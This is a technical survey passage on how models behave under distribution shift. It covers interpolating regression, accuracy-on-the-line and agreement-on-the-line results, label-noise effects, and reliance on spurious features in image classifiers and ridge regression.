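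Gaussian blur lowers the variance of the images, while Gaussian noise adds variance in the weak directions. The interpolator classified blurred images more accurately than clean ones and noisy images less accurately, as the rule predicts. These are the errors at the middle severity when all training labels were correct:

| training images | error on blurred images | error on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
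| 500 | 25.2% | 31.3% |
| 2,000 | 30.3% | 46.7% |

Fewer training images gave lower error in both cases and a smaller gap between the corruptions. Mallinar and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of overparameterisation, since reducing n raises p/n. Equivalently, the interpolator got worse with four times as much data, because 2,000 samples are closer to the double-descent peak at 3,072. The theory for tuned ridge regression suggests that a suitable penalty would remove this effect, so the comparison is a poor reason to discard data.

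A harder test combined blur and noise, which lowers the variance in the strong directions and raises it in the weak ones. For this shift, the rule predicts lower error when n/R is small and higher error when it is large. The combined corruption lowered the error with 500 training images and could raise it with 2,000. Mallinar and colleagues also created the opposite shift by adding noise to blurred images only along the 200 directions of highest variance. As predicted, this shift raised the error with 500 training images and lowered it with 2,000.

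The reversals are good evidence for the rule, because neither the type of corruption nor the total variance would explain them. The images also violate two of the theorem's assumptions, since their covariances do not share eigenvectors and no linear rule generates their labels. But the paper gives no values of n/R for the images, so the experiments test the direction of each change but not its size.

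### Neural networks

To see whether networks behave the same way, Mallinar and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 200 samples, each with either 20 or 2,000 Gaussian inputs. The hidden layers had 512 or 2,048 units, so every network had far more parameters than samples. The labels were a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and training continued until the networks fitted them almost exactly.

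The training variance of the j-th input was 1/(j ln³(j + 1)). One shift divided this variance by ln(j + 1), which lowers it for every input except the first and should help. The other shift multiplied it by ln(j + 1), which should hurt.

With 2,000 inputs, the first shift lowered the networks' error and the second raised it, as with the interpolator. With 20 inputs, both shifts raised the error, although the first, which was supposed to reduce it, raised it less. Changing the width didn't affect either pattern, even though extra width reduces error under shift in the random-feature theory.

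A second experiment used 400 samples, 10 strong inputs and the multipliers a = 2 and b = 0.1. The shift helped networks with 4,000 inputs, as predicted for mild overparameterisation, but did not clearly help those with 200 inputs.

Classical regression does not explain the failures with few inputs either. For least squares with 200 samples and 20 inputs, the trace formula predicts that the first shift would reduce the excess risk from 20σ²/n to about 10σ²/n, but the networks' error rose. This is probably because a network can fit noise with a nonlinear function of a few inputs, which a linear model of those inputs cannot represent. Regression on the network's gradient features, as in the kernel regime, might be a better comparison.

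The image networks behaved like the networks with few inputs. Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11.7 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after flipping between 10% and 90% of the labels. They turned off weight decay and data augmentation so that the network could fit the flipped labels exactly. Blur and noise both raised the network's error, though blur raised it less, whereas blur had lowered the linear interpolator's error.

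Unlike plain linear regression, a network can have far more parameters than input dimensions, and in these experiments the number of input dimensions determined whether the linear prediction held. Mallinar and colleagues cite a possible explanation from earlier work on two-layer networks, in which gradient descent favours linear decision boundaries when input dimensions greatly outnumber samples, whatever the network's width. The prediction failed for networks with many parameters but fewer input dimensions than training samples, which describes most practical networks. In *Veridical Deep Learning in Hard Regimes*, Zane (2026) therefore claims support from fully connected networks only for the high-dimensional case.

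## Why accuracy before and after a shift often falls on a line

In the random-feature theory, error after a covariate shift is an exact linear function of error before it when only the network's width varies. Experimenters have found a similar pattern in real image classifiers that differ in much more than width. In 2018, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.1, by closely following the original procedure. Classifiers did worse on it, but as Tripuraneni and colleagues recount, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original test set tended to come with 1.7 more points on the new one.

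In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests. For each shift, they plotted every model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy and fitted a straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

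| training data | shifted test data | models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of the data collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the data collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
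| rendered objects (YCB) | the same objects with new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |

Changing a model's size or regularisation, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line. The classical bounds for shifted data don't predict this, because they tightly constrain accuracy after the shift only when it is nearly equal to accuracy before it. In these experiments, the models' accuracy after the shift was well below their accuracy before it, but the models still fell close to a line.

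### The probit scale and effective robustness

The fits in the table use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 95% has 1.64 and 99% has 2.33. Raw accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line in raw accuracy can hold only over a limited range, while probits have no upper limit.

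Suppose the line has a slope of 2/3 and passes through zero. A model with 95% in-distribution accuracy then has a probit of 1.10 after the shift, which is an accuracy of about 86%. A model with 99% has a probit of 1.55 after the shift, or about 94% accuracy. The second model is four points more accurate before the shift and about eight points more accurate after it, even though the slope is below 1. One extra point of in-distribution accuracy corresponds to about 0.7 points after the shift when in-distribution accuracy is near 50%, 1.4 near 95% and 3 near 99%.

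Baek, Jiang and colleagues (*Agreement-on-the-Line*, 2022) fitted a line to CIFAR-10.1 with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. That line maps 95% accuracy before the shift to 87.9% after it, and 96% to 89.6%, so one extra point before the shift corresponds to 1.7 points after it, the rate Recht and colleagues reported.

More accurate models usually do better after a shift, so a fair measure of robustness has to subtract the effect of accuracy. Effective robustness, a term from Taori and colleagues (2020), is how far a model's accuracy after the shift lies above the line for models trained only on in-distribution data. With the slope of 2/3, a model that scores 95% before the shift and 90% after it has an effective robustness of about 4 points. A model that scores 99% and 94% has none, although it is more accurate on both test sets.

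Pretraining on other data sometimes produced effective robustness in the experiments of Miller and colleagues. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, with higher accuracy before and after the shift. On iWildCam, where models identify animals in photos from new camera traps, the pretrained networks fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks learn something from ImageNet's varied camera angles that they don't learn from the camera-trap photos, whereas FMoW's satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

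ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 images, without any training on CIFAR-10, followed a line closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Nothing in their training favoured the old test set, yet they still did worse on the new one. Part of the usual drop therefore probably comes from harder images and part from training on the old distribution.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line follows from geometry. The model has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class are Gaussian with mean ym, where m is a vector of p numbers, and standard deviation ν in every direction. The shift changes m to am + bΔ and ν to cν, where a, b and c are positive constants and Δ is a unit vector in a random direction that doesn't depend on the classifier.

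A linear classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx. It is right when yθᵀx is positive, and this quantity is Gaussian with mean θᵀm and standard deviation ν‖θ‖. The probit of the classifier's accuracy is therefore θᵀm/(ν‖θ‖). After the shift it becomes

(aθᵀm + bθᵀΔ)/(cν‖θ‖) = (a/c) · (probit before the shift) + (b/(cν)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The last factor is the component of a random unit vector along the classifier's own direction. In p dimensions it is only about 1/√p in size. The theorem makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − δ,

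|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (a/c) Φ⁻¹(accuracy)| ≤ (b/(cν)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/p).

The slope is 2/3 if the class means move a third closer together or the noise grows by half. With b/(cν) = 1 and 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.049. A classifier with 95% accuracy before the shift then has between 85.3% and 87.4% after it. With 100 inputs, the range is 80% to 91%.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier was trained, which may be why such different methods share a line. In simulations with 100,000 inputs, nearest neighbours and random forests also followed the predicted line, though the theorem covers only linear classifiers. The model gets the intercept wrong, or at least leaves it out. Its line always maps 50% accuracy before the shift to 50% after it, whereas the six strongly linear fits in the main results of Baek and colleagues have intercepts between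 −0.16 and −0.31. Those tasks have many classes, so 50% has no special meaning, and it's hard to say how much the mismatch counts against the model.

Under the model, accuracies before and after the shift should also stop falling on a line when the inputs have different variances in different directions and the shift adds equal noise to all of them. For example, two inputs might have variances of 1 and 0.01 and class means of ±1.645 and ±0.1645. A classifier that uses only the high-variance input and one that uses only the low-variance input both have 95% accuracy. If the shift adds noise of variance 0.25 to each input, the first classifier drops to 93% and the second to 63%. If the variance of the added noise is instead 0.25 times each input's variance, both drop to 93%.

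Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise to the test images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. This is good evidence that the covariance matters, because the two kinds of noise had similar magnitude. But the result doesn't explain why fog, which also changes the covariance, gives an R² of 0.990.

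### Linear relations between regression errors

The line in the random-feature theory relates squared errors, with no probit scale. Past the interpolation threshold and without a penalty, the excess risk is C + A · n/(N − n), and only n/(N − n) depends on the width N. This holds both with and without the shift, so eliminating n/(N − n) gives a straight line. Its slope is the ratio of the two values of A,

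slope = (ω + avg[t_j(1 − k_j)]) / (ω + avg[s_j(1 − k_j)]),

where k_j is again the share of the coefficient that the fit retains along direction j. In the earlier example with training variances of 2 and 0.5, the hard shift gives

shifted risk ≈ 0.06 + 1.23 × unshifted risk,

and the slope for the easy shift is 0.91. A slope above 1 means that the shift moves test variance to directions the model has learned poorly.

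For least squares with many samples, the points fall on a line through the origin as the sample size n varies. The slope is the multiplier tr(Σ⁻¹Σ₀)/p, which is 50 for the taxi company's airport route.

The relation holds exactly only if the shares k_j stay fixed. Tripuraneni and colleagues find that it holds approximately with a ridge penalty but clearly fails when the model has fewer features than samples. It can also fail when the penalty varies. In the earlier example of a negative penalty, lowering λ from 0.2 to −0.1 raised the unshifted risk but lowered the shifted risk. So the theory explains a line for networks that differ in width, but Miller and colleagues observed one across models that also differed in architecture, regularisation and amount of data.

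### Similar models and monotonic relations

Mania and Sra start from the models' errors instead of the data's covariance. They assume, as Baek and colleagues describe it, that a less accurate model is rarely right on an input that a more accurate model gets wrong. If that never happened, one could order the inputs by difficulty, and each model would be right on every input up to some limit. If the models' limits ranked in the same order on both distributions, plotting their accuracy after the shift against their accuracy before it would give a rising curve.

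Mania and Sra also need a condition on the shift for the curve to be nearly straight. Miller and colleagues summarise it as requiring that the probability of certain joint errors by several models changes little. Mania and Sra checked the condition on replications of existing datasets, where the shifts are mild.

Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with images from a new hospital, lacks this stability. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Two such models can differ in correctness on at most 10% of the original images, but the best and worst at the new hospital must differ on at least 45% of the images there. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, and Miller and colleagues suspect that it arises partly because images from the same slide or hospital closely resemble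 each other.

Choosing the best model only requires that accuracy after the shift always rise with accuracy before it, even if the relation isn't a straight line. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel study this weaker property for ridge-regularised linear models under certain covariate shifts. They prove that squared errors before and after the shift are linearly related in the high-dimensional limit, and that misclassification rates are monotonically related.

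### Estimating accuracy without test labels

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate this line using only unlabelled data from the test distribution. They measured the agreement between two classifiers, which is the share of inputs on which they make the same prediction. Across pairs of neural networks, agreement after the shift was a linear function of agreement before it whenever the same was true of accuracy, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either.

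Their simpler method, ALine-S, takes four steps:

1. Compute the agreement of every pair of networks on in-distribution inputs and on unlabelled test inputs.
2. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line.
3. Put the probit of a network's in-distribution accuracy into that line.
4. Convert the result back to an accuracy.

A refinement, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular network agrees with the others after the shift. For every pair it assumes that

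average shifted probit accuracy = shifted probit agreement + slope × (average unshifted probit accuracy − unshifted probit agreement).

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured, so each pair of networks gives one linear equation in two unknown accuracies. Three or more networks give enough equations to solve for all the accuracies by least squares. The table compares the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, of ALine-D and ATC, an earlier method that estimates accuracy from a model's confidence.

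| shifted test data | accuracy slope | agreement slope | R² for accuracy | ALine-D error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.738 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.263 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

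Baek and colleagues describe the error in predicting accuracy from agreement as at most 2% where the line holds, but on CIFAR-10.2 it is nearly twice that because the agreement and accuracy lines have different slopes. For a network with 95% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. An R² near 1 for agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls on the same line.

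A practitioner with a single network can use checkpoints saved during its training as the other models. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1.

In these experiments, the accuracy and agreement lines matched only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests, nearest neighbours and linear models lay on the same accuracy line as the networks, but pairs of models within each of those three families had agreement lines with different slopes and intercepts from the accuracy line.

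### Why disagreement has the same slope

In regression, the natural measure of disagreement between two models is the average squared difference between their predictions. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, analyse this measure for random-feature regression with Gaussian inputs and linear labels. They find that when disagreement follows a line, that line has the same slope as the line for error but can have a different intercept.

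The excess risk is the bias plus the variance. For two networks with independent training samples and first layers, the disagreement, meaning the average squared difference between their predictions, is twice the variance. Past the threshold and without a penalty, the bias doesn't depend on width, so changing the width changes disagreement by twice as much as risk, both before and after the shift. The line relating disagreement before and after the shift therefore has the same slope as the line for risk. Their intercepts differ because risk includes the bias and disagreement doesn't.

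In the running example under the hard shift, the disagreement line has a slope of 1.23 and an intercept of about 0.02, compared with an intercept of 0.06 for the risk line. Using the disagreement line to estimate the shifted risk of an infinitely wide network gives 0.16, but the true value is 0.20. The estimate is too low because disagreement doesn't measure errors that every network makes.

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) extends the theory from regression to classification. It shows that agreement also follows the accuracy line for linear classifiers on Gaussian classes, when the classifiers are trained by gradient descent from random starting points. It approximates each trained classifier as a mixture of a random vector and the best possible classifier. The need for random starting points may explain why the linear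 models in the 2022 experiments behaved differently, since a standard fit of logistic or ridge regression doesn't depend on a random start.

They also prove a lower bound on how far agreement departs from a line, and the bound grows in proportion to how far accuracy departs from one. This supports using agreement as a check, because if the accuracy plot is badly scattered, the agreement plot should be scattered too.

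### Curved relations

The relation between the two accuracies can also be precise but nonlinear. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied subpopulation shift, where the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. For example, a majority group made up 90% of the training data and half of the test data. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In three of the datasets, the group was correlated with the label, as when most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors.

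When Liang and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the minority group against their accuracy on the majority group, the points formed a crescent. The crescent was most curved in datasets where group and label were correlated, and controlled experiments confirmed that a stronger correlation made it more curved. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

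Suppose majority accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while minority accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. If the majority group makes up 90% of the in-distribution data, in-distribution accuracy rises from 87% to 90.5%. On a test set split evenly between the two groups, accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%.

The crescent is not mathematically necessary, because choosing between two models with a weighted coin flip for each input can reach any point on the straight line between them. However, the trained models stayed well away from such lines. Liang and colleagues also found that agreement-based methods systematically overestimate accuracy when group and label are correlated. The regression example above suggests that this happens because networks that rely on the same misleading cue make the same errors.

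### Label noise and negative relations

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which the relation turns negative. In the paper's linear model, a few signal features determine the label, and the other features, called nuisance features, are irrelevant to it. The shift adds a random vector to the nuisance features and does not change the signal features, so a classifier that used only the signal features would be unaffected.

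Suppose the learned classifier puts weight on K nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let the average shift lower the classifier's score by at least γ per unit of absolute nuisance weight. The total nuisance weight is at least τK, so the average drop is at least γτK. The random part of the shift is independent across features, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation ρ, so it changes the score by at most about ρM√K. If no positive score exceeds S, and S is at most γτK, the shift flips a positively classified point with probability at least

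1 − exp(−K(τγ − S/K)² / (2ρ²M²)).

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, ρ = 1 and S = 3, the bound is 86% for 100 nuisance features and nearly 100% for 400. The bound rises because the average drop grows with K, while the random part grows only with √K.

Label noise increases the nuisance weights. A classifier that fits a wrong label exactly has to use nuisance features, because the signal features point to the right label. Noise is stored the same way in benign overfitting, where it does little harm until the test inputs change in the nuisance directions. A larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy at every noise level. With noisy labels, it also lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, which produced the negative relation between the two.

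The result depends heavily on γ, because the shift has to push consistently against the classifier's weights. Miller and colleagues instead assume that the shift's direction is independent of the classifier. If the average shift had a random sign in each nuisance feature, γ would typically shrink as 1/√K, and adding nuisance features would no longer strengthen the bound. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact orthogonality is unlikely and that slight misalignment is enough. But in their simulations, the relation between accuracy before and after the shift was clearly negative only when the shift lay within about 45 degrees of the direction most harmful to the classifier. The push also makes points classified as negative harder to flip, so harming both classes requires a mixture of shifts, which Sanyal and colleagues cover in a corollary.

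Nuisance features that correlate with the label in training can contribute to a negative relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning more than 400 pretrained networks on satellite images from FMoW, after making geographic region predictive of the label in training and adding label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation was positive for networks trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that did not fit all the noise. On coloured MNIST digits, the relation also turned negative only at higher noise levels.

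So a correlation between region and label was not enough by itself to reverse the relation, and neither was noise that the networks didn't fit. A noise level of 0.5 is far above what most curated datasets contain. The experiments show that the reversal can happen in real networks, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

### What the line says about benchmarks and pretrained models

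Two recent papers attribute the many straight lines to the benchmarks rather than to harmful shortcuts being rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular test sets lack shifts in which a shortcut learned in training becomes harmful. On such test sets, ordinary training often performs best, and a method designed to avoid shortcuts has little chance to show an advantage.

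*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the line can come from pooling unlike test examples. Suppose that, from weaker to better models, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on nine-tenths of a test set and falls from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 78% to 85%. The paper's method, OODSelect, searches standard benchmarks for subsets where higher accuracy before the shift does not go with higher accuracy after it. Any search for examples that better models get wrong would turn up a few by chance, but the images in some of these subsets share a recognisable theme, which suggests that chance is not the only explanation.

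Researchers studying pretrained models increasingly correct for the line before looking for other effects. *CNS-Bench* does this for DeiT3, a family of vision transformers in which larger models lose less accuracy under gradual image changes. After controlling for in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between model size and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.36, so size had no benefit beyond the higher in-distribution accuracy that came with it.

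*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction to language models. It tracks a model's scores on several shifted test sets during fine-tuning and removes the part that in-distribution performance predicts. Only the remaining correlation between test sets counts as evidence that robustness to one shift carries over to another.

Methods for estimating accuracy without labels have also begun to use large pretrained models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that agreement and confidence methods rely entirely on the model under evaluation, and that a shift can bias that model's predictions. Its estimator adds the predictions of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. This should help with errors that similar networks share, provided the foundation model doesn't make them too.

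## Features that predict the label only in training

Errors that similar networks share often come from a spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in training but predicts it differently or not at all at test. For an example in linear regression, let the label y equal a core input x of variance 1, and let a second input s equal 3x throughout the training data. Any fit ax + bs with a + 3b = 1 has zero training error. The minimum-norm fit has coefficients proportional to (1, 3), so it is 0.1x + 0.3s, and s contributes nine-tenths of every prediction on the training data.

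If s becomes independent of x at test but keeps its variance of 9, the error is 0.9² × 1 + 0.3² × 9 = 1.62, compared with 1.0 for always predicting zero. If s flips sign to −3x, the fit predicts −0.8x and the error is 1.8² = 3.24.

The scale of s determines how much the fit depends on s. If s = cx in training, the share of the prediction that comes from s is c²/(1 + c²).

| training relation | minimum-norm fit | share from s | error, s independent | error, s flipped |
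|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = x/3 | 0.9x + 0.3s | 10% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| s = x | 0.5x + 0.5s | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| s = 3x | 0.1x + 0.3s | 90% | 1.62 | 3.24 |

A large input needs only a small coefficient to contribute a lot to the prediction, so a fit with small coefficients relies on it. Gradient descent from zero reaches such a fit because the contribution of s grows nine times as fast as that of x. Since s is three times as large as x, the gradient for its coefficient b is three times the gradient for a, the coefficient of x, and each unit of b adds three times as much to the prediction. The training error reaches zero before x has contributed much.

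This is formally a covariate shift, since y = x both in training and at test. The coefficient error (−0.9, 0.3) lies along the direction (3, −1), in which the training inputs do not vary, so more data of the same kind would not change it. If s were instead 3x plus independent noise, unpenalised least squares with more samples than features would be unbiased, so any systematic weight on s could only come from shrinkage.

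### How much ridge regression relies on a spurious feature

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) calculates this weight for Gaussian inputs with a core part and a spurious part of equal dimension. The label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, the paper replaces an example's core part with one from an unrelated example and computes the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. A model that doesn't use the spurious part has C = 0. The fit 0.1x + 0.3s has C = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

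When the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of inputs, C approaches

C = βᵀΣ(Σ + μI)⁻¹P_sΣβ,

where μ is the effective regularisation from the ridge formula and P_s sets the core coordinates to zero. The vector (Σ + μI)⁻¹Σβ is the average ridge fit, and P_sΣβ contains the covariances between the spurious inputs and the label. If s = cx plus independent noise of variance v, the formula becomes

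C = c² / (1 + c² + v + v/μ + μ).

C increases with the scale c and decreases with the independent variation v. As μ increases from zero, C rises until μ = √v and then falls, because a heavily penalised model predicts values close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove upper bounds with the same pattern for general covariances. In these bounds, the conditional covariance of the spurious part given the core part replaces v, and the largest variance of the spurious part along any direction replaces the scale.

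Bombari and Mondelli also prove a trade-off with in-distribution error. If the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough samples, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies where C is positive and still rising. The sample requirement is strong, because p/n must be below a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ when the eigenvalues average 1. They suggest that datasets such as MNIST, with about 30 samples per input, are large enough. That seems doubtful, since many pixels at the edges of MNIST images never vary, which would make the smallest eigenvalue zero.

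A numerical example shows the same trade-off with fewer samples. Take many independent pairs with s = 3x plus noise of variance 1, five samples per input, |β|² = 1 and σ² = 1. The exact ridge formula of Patil and colleagues gives these excess risks:

| effective regularisation μ | C | in-distribution excess risk | excess risk, s independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
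| 1 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

A higher C does not by itself mean a higher error after the shift, because C measures only systematic reliance on s. It leaves out the random coefficients that label noise produces, which average out across the pairs in C but not in the error. The in-distribution risk is lowest near μ = 0.15, where C is already 0.51, but the risk after the shift is also much lower there than without a penalty. With a tenth of the noise, the comparison reverses, and the excess risk after the shift is 0.66 at μ = 0.15 and 0.25 without a penalty.

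The formula also gives a linear account of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns rather than complicated ones. Bombari and Mondelli treat a feature as simple if a few strong directions hold most of its variance. The background of a photograph is a typical example because its pixels tend to vary together. They tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks by whitening the backgrounds to different degrees, which evens out the variance across directions. As the background's variance became more concentrated, C rose and in-distribution error fell.

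### Random features act like a stronger penalty

Linear regression with p < n and no penalty has C = 0 on average, but Bombari and Mondelli found that an overparameterised two-layer ReLU network kept a substantial C on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks even with almost no penalty. They explain the difference with random features. If the number of features N grows faster than n, the random-feature model makes nearly the same prediction on each new input, shifted or not, as linear regression with the penalty

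λ̃ = φω + λp/(m²N).

Here m is the activation's average slope, and ω is the measure of its nonlinearity used in the random-feature theory. Earlier equivalence results covered only training and test error, which do not determine C.

With λ = 0, this leaves the penalty φω that the earlier theory also gives at infinite width. In a simulation with 2,000 samples, the penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and the random-feature model had a clearly positive C. A nearly linear activation had about a tenth of that penalty and a C close to zero. This matches the network results qualitatively, but the trained networks also learn their features, and nobody measured an equivalent penalty for them.

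In this regime, extra features either leave the equivalent penalty unchanged or reduce it, because φω doesn't depend on N and the other term shrinks as N grows. According to the formula, then, width itself is not the problem.

### Larger models and minority groups

Experiments on classifiers, however, showed that larger models can rely more on spurious features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on two image datasets in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, which correlates with gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. The researchers treated each combination of label and spurious attribute as a group and mainly measured the error on the worst group.

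They weighted the training examples so that every group counted equally. On CelebA they varied the width of a convolutional network from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random features of a pretrained network's output. Average test error fell with size on both datasets, but worst-group error rose:

| dataset | best small model | models with zero training error |
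|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best |

The large models fitted every minority example in training, so their errors came from memorising those examples without learning a pattern that applies to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues reproduced this with 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The spurious inputs in these examples were much less noisy than the core inputs. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off near 55% for large ones.

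The minimum-norm solution favours the spurious input s because using s to predict the label leaves smaller squared residuals. Suppose s equals the label, ±1, in 900 of 1,000 training examples and has the opposite sign in the other 100, while x equals the label plus noise of variance 1. Predicting the label with s gives an error of 2 on 100 examples, so the squared residuals sum to 400. Predicting it with x gives a sum of about 1,000. An overparameterised model fits these residuals using many weak noise inputs, as in benign overfitting. This increases the squared length of its coefficient vector in proportion to the sum, so the vector is shorter when the model uses s than when it uses x.

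Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for maximum-margin classifiers. The worst-group error is at least two-thirds with enough noise inputs, but below a quarter with only the core and spurious inputs. The theorem applies only when fewer than one example in 2,000 is from the minority, but the simulations show the same effect when one in ten is.

Weighting examples loses its effect on models that fit every example, but removing examples still changes the solution. Subsampling discards majority examples until the groups are equal. With 100 examples of each kind, copying s still leaves a sum of 400, but copying x leaves only about 200. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with weighted examples, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error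 of 11.3%.

These results are compatible with the theorem that more features do not hurt random-feature regression under covariate shift. The theorem covers squared error, a signal with no preferred direction, and unpenalised models already past the interpolation threshold. Sagawa and colleagues compare models on both sides of the threshold, and their signal lies in the core inputs alone. The small models did well only because the example weights still affected them; without weights, worst-group error was poor at every size. In the simulations, larger models had lower worst-group error when the groups were balanced or when noise replaced the spurious inputs.

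### Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Deleting s works perfectly in the s = 3x example. However, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting a spurious feature can raise the error when the core inputs do not determine the fit. Suppose the label is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the spurious feature is s = x₁ + αx₂, and the only training example has x = (1, 0), s = 1 and a label of 2. Without s, the minimum-norm fit is 2x₁. With s, it is x₁ + s, which equals 2x₁ + αx₂. The true coefficient of x₂ is 2, so the fit with s is better whenever α is between 0 and 4.

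The general condition follows from the excess-risk identity. Let s = γᵀx, and let u and b be the parts of β and γ orthogonal to all the training inputs. Without s, the coefficient error is u. Including s gives it some weight w and changes the error to u − wb. Removing s therefore raises the excess risk exactly when

2w · bᵀΣ₀u > w² · bᵀΣ₀b.

The weight w depends on how β and γ align in the directions covered by training, and the other terms depend on how they align in the remaining directions. If the two alignments have the same sign and w isn't too large, s helps to make up for the directions that training didn't cover. Even when the dataset is balanced, so that s and the label are independent, either fit can have the lower error.

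Khani and Liang tested this with two-layer networks trained on 1,000 labelled examples. In one task, the label was the left of two handwritten digits, and the spurious feature was the label of the right digit, which matched the left digit in 90% of cases. In the other, the network predicted from CelebA photographs whether a person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether they wore earrings. "Without s" means that the network saw only the images.

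| test group | share of data | accuracy with s | accuracy without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing s reduced average accuracy only slightly, but some groups gained or lost more than ten points. All this assumes that s has the same relation to the core inputs at test time as in training. When Khani and Liang gave each CelebA photograph the less favourable value of s, the accuracy of the model that used s dropped to 66.7%, so removing s is worthwhile if that relation may change.

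Removing one of several spurious features can also increase the weight on the others. The network was less robust to changes in the earrings feature when it no longer had a hair-colour feature.

Unlabelled data can recover most of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the network with s to label 50,000 more CelebA photographs and trained a network without s on both sets. It scored 83.2% overall, and changing s could not affect its predictions.

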